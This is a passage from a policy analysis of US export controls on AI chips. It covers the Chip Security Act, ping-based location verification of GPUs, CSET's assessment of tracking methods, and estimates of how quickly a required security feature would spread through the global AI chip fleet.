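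Smaller buyers could avoid the condition. In countries facing partial restrictions, each firm could receive up to 1,700 Nvidia H100s or their equivalent a year without a license, with no countrywide limit, so ten front companies could have imported 17,000 chips. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would scrap the wider rule containing these provisions, which left little time to see whether the condition worked.

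BIS moved quickly again on November 16, 2026, when it announced a rule to restrict Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. The rule took effect three days later, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Overseas data centers now need a license to supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China. Earlier US rules rated an H100 at about 15,800 points, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s if BIS used the same scale. Data centers already above the limit have until February 17, 2027.

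The rule controls who uses the chips and doesn't require a security feature, but it gives Nvidia a reason to watch its customers more closely. On November 30, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence monitoring software, as Martin reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). This seems to be the closest any chip maker has come to a public security mandate for AI accelerators, though Nvidia gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Nvidia announced its plans for complying with the BIS rule on the same day, while Congress was considering its own location checks, so government pressure probably influenced the decision more than customer demand did.

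BIS can also attach conditions to individual licenses. The US still reviews sales to China of Nvidia's H200, an older chip, case by case. These licenses are generally confidential, so it's hard to know whether any for Nvidia or AMD chips require location checks.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

A law would be harder to reverse than a BIS rule. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill covered chips in export categories 3A090 and 4A090, which include high-performance AI chips and computers containing them.

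The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the bill in March 2026. This version would require a "chip security mechanism" on covered products that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for illegal diversion. Chips that stay in the US would be exempt, though makers might build the feature into those too.

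The revised text gave the government more time, as Rehman shows in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). This table's last column assumes that the March version becomes law in December 2026.

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a security mechanism on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment | December 2027 |
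| Require reports when a check fails | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment | December 2027 |
| Assess stronger mechanisms | One year after enactment | Two years after enactment | December 2028 |
| Require stronger mechanisms judged appropriate | Compulsory | Optional, within two years of the assessment | December 2030 |

The Commerce Department could act before these deadlines. But the first requirement covers only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the law takes effect, so it is a poor tool for forcing a new circuit into a chip. Commerce would probably have to rely on inspections, or on software that works with existing hardware, until it had assessed stronger mechanisms.

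The permitted methods vary greatly in strength. Newsroom America lists facility inspections, company attestations and ping-based location signals. An attestation here is a company's statement about where its chips are, and it may involve no cryptography. If Commerce accepted such statements alone, it could meet the first deadline without any change to the chips, but a dishonest company could lie.

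It isn't entirely clear who would choose the method. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, which supports the bill, says it leaves the choice to companies but lets Commerce require additional mechanisms. Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, reads the March text as giving Commerce the choice. Under the quoted wording, the Commerce secretary must require a mechanism, which doesn't rule out letting companies pick one.

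Rehman also objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections rather than random ones. A data center owner who knows the inspection date could borrow servers to replace missing ones. Surprise inspections would make this harder, and they don't need to cover every chip. If 5% of a site's chips are missing, an inspector who looks for 50 randomly chosen serial numbers has about a 92% chance of finding at least one missing.

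CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* argues that the bill, which the group is campaigning for, forbids the kill switches and backdoors that Nvidia objects to. But the clause it quotes only bars interpreting the Act as requiring a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A company could still add one voluntarily, and Congress could require one later.

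The Act would still go further than the Pentagon's 2007 TPM rule, because it would require someone to use the security mechanism. BIS would receive a report whenever the mechanism still failed, after a reasonable time for repairs, to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. An exporter that ignored the rules would presumably be violating export law, and the penalties for that are much more serious than losing a Windows logo.

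### Where the bill stands

In early December 2026, the Act was close to becoming law. Its supporters wanted to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The effort was already under way in July, when *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported on a plan to include three export-control bills in it.

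On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed all three chip measures for the first time, according to the Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congressional leaders expected to release the final text within days, so its deadlines could still differ from those in the March version.

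The other two bills would restrict sales directly. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. It also contains language on Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centers. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment.

Being included in the negotiations doesn't guarantee that the Chip Security Act will become law. In 2025, Nvidia lobbied with White House support to remove a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from that year's defense bill. Nineteen months have passed since Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. If it passes in December and Commerce takes the full year allowed for the first requirement, the total wait will be 31 months.

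### How ping-based verification works

A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. The number is new each time, so the chip can't prepare its answer in advance.

The delay sets a maximum distance. If the signal travels at speed v and the round trip takes time t, the chip can be no farther away than

d = vt / 2

Suppose a buyer says that a chip is in Malaysia, and a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from it in 15 milliseconds. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so the signal covered at most 3,000 kilometers there and back, and the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 1,900 kilometers away, so the chip can't be there if the signal traveled by fiber.

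Radio signals travel through air at about 300 kilometers per millisecond. If a smuggler could use a radio link for the whole route, a 15-millisecond reply could come from up to 2,250 kilometers away and would no longer rule out Hainan. A careful regulator would therefore require a faster reply or place the landmark closer to the data center. The time the chip takes to sign its answer also counts toward the reply time, and at fiber speed, every extra 5 milliseconds adds 500 kilometers to the maximum distance.

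A slow reply proves little, because the chip may be far away or the network may be congested. An owner can add delay but can't make a signal travel faster than light, so the method is better at confirming that a chip is nearby than at finding a missing one. Several landmarks can narrow down the location, since the chip has to be within the maximum distance that each landmark's reply time allows.

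GPS is more precise, but AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that its signals often can't get through data center walls and that attackers can fake them. The ping method also gives away less information. According to Transformer, it doesn't reveal a chip's exact location or the data the chip is processing.

Forwarding the landmark's messages through a computer in Malaysia wouldn't hide that a smuggled chip is in China, because the round trip would still include the distance to China. But if the smuggler extracted the chip's secret key, the computer in Malaysia could sign the reply itself.

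In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by a key. Their prototype recognized GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. A working system would have to tell apart far more GPUs, whose owners might try to fool it.

### What CSET found

The most detailed public assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026 through CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. They judged each method by whether its results are verifiable, accurate and secure, and whether inspectors or servers can repeat the check.

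The methods considered were inspections in person, by mail and by video, inventory software, and several ways to locate a chip electronically. Only in-person inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some also had problems with accuracy or verifiability.

The team simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how many diverted chips each method would detect per dollar. Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than ping checks in any scenario. This finding comes from a model, and nobody has published results from a national program that could test the model's assumptions.

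Ping checks become cheaper relative to inspections as the number of chips grows, because adding a chip to an automated system costs much less than sending someone to inspect it. CSET still wants inspectors to follow up on suspicious results. Suppose the US tracked a million exported chips and 2% were offline at any time for repairs, storage or network problems. Those 20,000 chips would look much like smuggled ones, and telling them apart would require further investigation.

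CSET concluded that ping checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial" cost. An earlier study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. That sum could hardly pay for investigating thousands of alerts around the world, so it is probably better read as the cost of a basic technical system.

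The researchers also warned that the shortcomings of location verification limit its value and have received too little attention. Some smugglers might give up because of the extra cost, but Feldgoise said there is no way to know how many.

CSET advises BIS to let companies choose their method at first, and to consider requiring a particular one only after a testing period. The Chip Security Act also includes a choice of methods, but CSET would allow only those that meet all four of its criteria, which for now excludes inventory software. Under the Act, Commerce could accept weaker methods.

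CSET also wants one organization to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be. A chip may pass from its designer to a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the user, and each sale is a chance to lose track of it. BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party could take on this role. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, which would avoid leaving chip makers to check on their own customers.

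### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, objected to the tracking mandates in March 2026, calling them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Bot Mutiny, Representative Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, recalled Nvidia's private reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this" in a November 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review.

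The basic method works, although, as the association says, nobody has tested these checks at the scale the bill would require. The Heritage Foundation notes that developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s, which were already common before Cotton introduced the bill. Nvidia's November 30 announcement is also better evidence of feasibility than Foster's memory of a private conversation, because it is a public commitment that Nvidia's customers and the government can verify.

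Feasibility also depends on the precision required. Voltgrid News cites CSET's estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. A signal in fiber travels that distance and back in only a third of a millisecond, so reaching this accuracy would require a landmark close to the chip and a very fast network. Twenty-mile accuracy is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to tell which of two neighboring data centers has the chip.

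Even a correct location may not reveal a violation. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be serving an American cloud company or an intermediary with ties to China. The GPU would pass a location check in both cases. This is a good argument against relying on location alone, and the November BIS rule on remote access is aimed at the same gap. It is a weaker argument against checking location at all, since checks could still catch GPUs smuggled into China.

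### Whether buyers would turn to other chips

An export condition is less effective if buyers can easily get chips without the required feature, but most currently can't. AMD's accelerators would face the same US rules as Nvidia's, and demand for Nvidia's chips still exceeds supply. A buyer in Malaysia who refused a chip because it responds to location checks would have to wait for another supplier or accept a less capable product.

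Honest buyers also have little to lose from a software check that doesn't slow down their work. A failed ping check would only trigger a report. Buyers would have more reason to leave if the feature could shut down a chip, as it could under the licensing bill that Foster now plans to introduce in 2027, according to Newsroom America.

Chinese buyers are the most likely to reject chips with a location feature, partly because their government may tell them to. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Beijing was therefore already willing to hold back US chips that Chinese companies wanted, and a location feature would give it another reason to do so.

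Nvidia has little revenue left to lose in China. It has stopped selling licensed H200s there, and its sales of less advanced chips there came to $2.4 billion in the October 2026 quarter, about 2% of its total revenue. Losing buyers in other countries would cost Nvidia far more. It would also weaken the US government's control over AI chips, since a foreign chip maker's customers might never need a US license. Nvidia could lose those buyers if Chinese companies began exporting competitive accelerators in large numbers, or if other governments came to see American chips as a security risk.

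## How quickly a requirement on new AI chips would reach the fleet

If every new AI chip had to include a given security feature, chips with the feature would probably supply half of the world's AI computing power within about a year of the first shipments. A PC fleet would take almost four years to reach the halfway point. But a feature that needs a new circuit could take two years or more to reach the first chip, and most of the older chips would still be running long after the new ones outnumbered them.

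### How fast the fleet is growing

The AI fleet changes quickly mainly because it grows quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year as of November 2026. Epoch AI also estimates that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. These figures are consistent, because a total eventually grows at the same rate as the additions to it.

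In an older, higher estimate, Epoch AI found that quarterly sales of computing power had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. That period includes 2023, when growth was roughly sixfold. Signs of a further slowdown since 2024 aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

Such growth also gets harder to pay for. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) forecast that computing capacity would grow two- to threefold in 2026, but reported that yearly spending on AI chips and data centers was already approaching $1 trillion. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the largest AI supercomputer of 2030 would cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power if trends continued. A growth factor of 2.0 to 3.3 therefore seems reasonable for the next year or two, with more risk of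 slower growth after that.

### How long AI chips stay in use

The lifetime of AI chips is uncertain because most are only a few years old. Epoch AI considers three to six years likely. The large cloud companies spread the cost of their hardware over about five or six years in their accounts, according to Fortune (2026). Hudson Labs reports that in 2025 Amazon cut its estimate of the useful life of some servers from six years to five, while Meta extended its own estimate to 5.5.

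Nvidia defends a figure of four to six years for the useful life of AI chips. Critics including the investor Michael Burry think two or three years is more realistic, according to SpaceDaily, which also cites a Meta study that found an annual failure rate of 9%.

Much of this dispute is about when a chip stops making enough money, which matters to investors. How quickly a security requirement reaches the fleet depends on when operators switch old chips off, which can be much later. Goedecke notes that in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server with A100s, GPUs that Nvidia introduced in 2020. Google says it has eight-year-old TPUs in full use. An average life of five years, or a retirement rate of 20% a year, is a reasonable starting point, but these examples suggest that five years may be too short.

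### A worked example

Suppose the fleet has 100 units of computing power on the day the first compliant chips ship. Every new chip has the feature and no older one does. The fleet grows 2.6-fold a year, and owners retire chips of all ages at a rate of 20% a year.

After one year, the fleet has 260 units. About 82 of the original units are still running, so the other 178, or 68%, have the feature. After two years, the fleet has 676 units, of which 67 are original, so 90% have the feature.

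The adoption formula gives the time to reach half. It uses continuous rates, so 2.6-fold growth becomes g = ln 2.6, or 0.96. With r at 0.2, the time is

ln 2 / (r + g) = 0.69 / 1.16 = 0.6 years

or about seven months. With r at 0.18 and no growth, as in the PC fleet, it is 3.9 years.

Two years after a requirement takes effect, two-thirds of the original computing power is still running, and the share without the feature is small only because the fleet has grown so much. Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Growth of 2.6-fold would bring that to 52 million by the end of 2026. If a requirement took effect then, the equivalent of about 35 million H100s without the feature would still be running at the end of 2028, about 20 times the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

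Even 10% may be too low. Because the fleet is growing so fast, few chips are near the end of their lives. If every chip lasted exactly five years, about 95% of the original computing power would still be running after two years, and the share without the feature would be 14% instead of 10%. Replacing the oldest machines first speeds up adoption in PCs, but it slows adoption at first in AI chips because so few are old enough to replace.

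### How quickly Blackwell took over

The example assumes that all new chips have the feature from the first day, but chip makers keep selling the previous generation for a while. Nvidia's move from Hopper chips to Blackwell, which first shipped in late 2024, shows how long this overlap can last. The table is calculated from Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's quarterly sales, and its last two columns cover all sales from the start of 2022.

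| Quarter | Blackwell's share of new GPUs | Share of new computing power | Share of all GPUs sold | Share of all computing power sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 17% | 41% | 3% | 11% |
| January–March 2025 | 43% | 77% | 10% | 29% |
| April–June 2025 | 63% | 87% | 17% | 42% |
| July–September 2025 | 86% | 95% | 25% | 54% |

Blackwell therefore took about 11 months to make up more than half of the computing power Nvidia had sold. With the same gradual changeover, the worked example also gives about 11 months instead of seven.

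These figures are estimates, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that most of its 90% intervals span a factor of about two. It also does not subtract retired chips. Nvidia's chief executive put the number of Blackwell GPUs at 3 million by October 2025, compared with Epoch's 2.54 million, so the changeover may have been slightly faster than estimated.

Chips also take time to install. In May 2025, the cloud company CoreWeave said installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Epoch AI assumed a delay of one or two quarters when it estimated that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running.

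### The wait before the first shipment

A feature that needs a new circuit has to wait for a chip whose design can still be changed. Nvidia first shipped the A100 in June 2020, the H100 around October 2022, Blackwell in late 2024 and Rubin in the second half of 2026, so a new generation arrives roughly every two years. AMD releases new models about once a year. It began shipping the MI325X in early 2025, the MI350X a few months later and the MI455X in 2026.

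Chip makers rarely publish the date when they finalize a design. But a finished design commonly needs a year or more to reach large-scale production, so a requirement announced in December 2026 would probably be too late for the chips AMD plans for 2027. AMD's 2028 models would be the first that could realistically include the required feature. If Nvidia keeps to its two-year schedule, its next new generation would come in late 2028, and a feature that missed it might have to wait until 2030.

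Nvidia also updates its chips between generations. The B300 followed the B200 by about half a year and changed the chip's logic as well as its memory. An update like this could include a new security circuit, but only if engineers had planned for it well in advance.

Designing the security hardware also takes time. Caliptra took 16 months from public announcement to version 1.0, and chip makers could build the finished version into a processor only after that. A chip maker that uses its own design can skip the negotiations that slowed Caliptra, so two to four years is a reasonable estimate for new silicon.

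New firmware should be faster. No published figure seems to exist for how long a chip maker takes to write, test and release a new security check. However, PC makers had 13 months to prepare for Secure Boot, which was also mainly a firmware change. Nvidia has fewer companies to coordinate, so it might need only six months.

If the feature is already in the chip, owners only have to turn it on. EA gave *Battlefield 6* players two months or less to do this. Data centers would probably test a change more carefully than gamers do, so the first row of this table is optimistic.

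| What the feature needs | Wait before it takes effect | Time to reach half of computing power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 to 2 months | Weeks, if owners comply | 2 to 3 months |
| New firmware, on new chips only | 6 to 13 months | 7 months | 13 to 20 months |
| New silicon | 2 to 4 years | 11 months | 3 to 5 years |

The totals are for a requirement that covers every chip maker, and they exclude installation. If owners also had to install the new firmware on their existing chips, half of the fleet could comply soon after the deadline.

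Activation could already reach a large part of the fleet, because Fleet Intelligence can check the firmware of Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin GPUs. If Nvidia's sales have grown with the rest of the market since September 2025, these two generations now make up roughly four-fifths of the computing power it has sold. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing power, so it could require firmware checks on about half of the world's total without changing any chips. Location checks would need additional software, and owners could still refuse to update.

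For new silicon, most of the wait comes before the first shipment, whereas for PCs most of it comes afterward. Faster growth doesn't shorten the wait before shipment, but it increases the amount of computing power installed without the feature. During a two-year wait, a fleet that grows 2.6-fold a year becomes almost seven times larger, and all of the added computing power lacks the feature. The March text of the Chip Security Act sets a December 2030 date for stronger mechanisms, which would allow several more years of purchases of chips without them.

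### What matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time. It starts from the worked example and counts from the first compliant shipment.

| Assumption changed | Time to reach half | Share without the feature after two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | 10% |
| Growth of 2.0-fold a year | 9 months | 17% |
| Growth of 3.3-fold a year | 6 months | 6% |
| Average life of 2.5 years | 6 months | 7% |
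| Average life of 8 years | 8 months | 12% |
| 80% of new computing power covered | 10 months | 28% |
| 60% of new computing power covered | 19 months | 46% |

While the boom continues, coverage affects the speed of adoption more than any plausible change in growth or chip lifetime. If only Nvidia's chips, which make up 60% of new computing power, had the feature, it would take more than a year and a half to reach half the fleet, and the share would never pass 60%. If growth stopped completely, reaching half the fleet would take about three and a half years even with full coverage, much as it does for PCs.

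Chip lifetime has little effect on the share of the fleet with the feature, but a large effect on the amount of old hardware still in use. After two years, 45% of the original computing power is still running if chips last 2.5 years on average, and 78% if they last eight. Lifetimes therefore matter more than the table suggests if the concern is what a developer could do with chips that lack the feature.

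### Shares of chips, computing power and countries

The answer also depends on whether we count chips or computing power. When Blackwell supplied 54% of the computing power Nvidia had sold, it made up 25% of the GPUs, because each Blackwell GPU counts as about 2.5 H100s. Similarly, Epoch AI estimates that shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the computing power shipped doubled.

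Adoption will look slower to an inspector looking for smuggled chips, who has to count individual devices, than to someone tracking the capacity to train large models. Computing power can also be measured in more than one way. Capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year when measured by an Epoch index of how well chips run AI agents, rather than by their peak speed. At that rate, half of the capacity would have the feature in less than five months.

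Coverage would vary even more by country. According to Epoch AI, 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China, which leaves about 18% for everywhere else. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* counted only large systems and put the US at about 75% and China at 15%. Leaving China aside, a rule that applied only to US exports would therefore cover less than a fifth of the world's new computing power, unless chipmakers also added the feature to chips sold in the US. In Malaysia, the same rule could cover nearly every new chip.

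Growth in computing power also varies by country. In a country where it grew only 1.3-fold a year, compliant chips would take 18 months to provide half of the computing power, even if every new chip complied.

In China, a US requirement might never reach half of the fleet. Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the country's main source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed, and Huawei would have no reason to follow an American rule. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which Epoch AI's smuggling estimates leave out because the chips never enter China. A location feature could therefore be common in the chips Chinese companies rent but stay rare in the ones they own.
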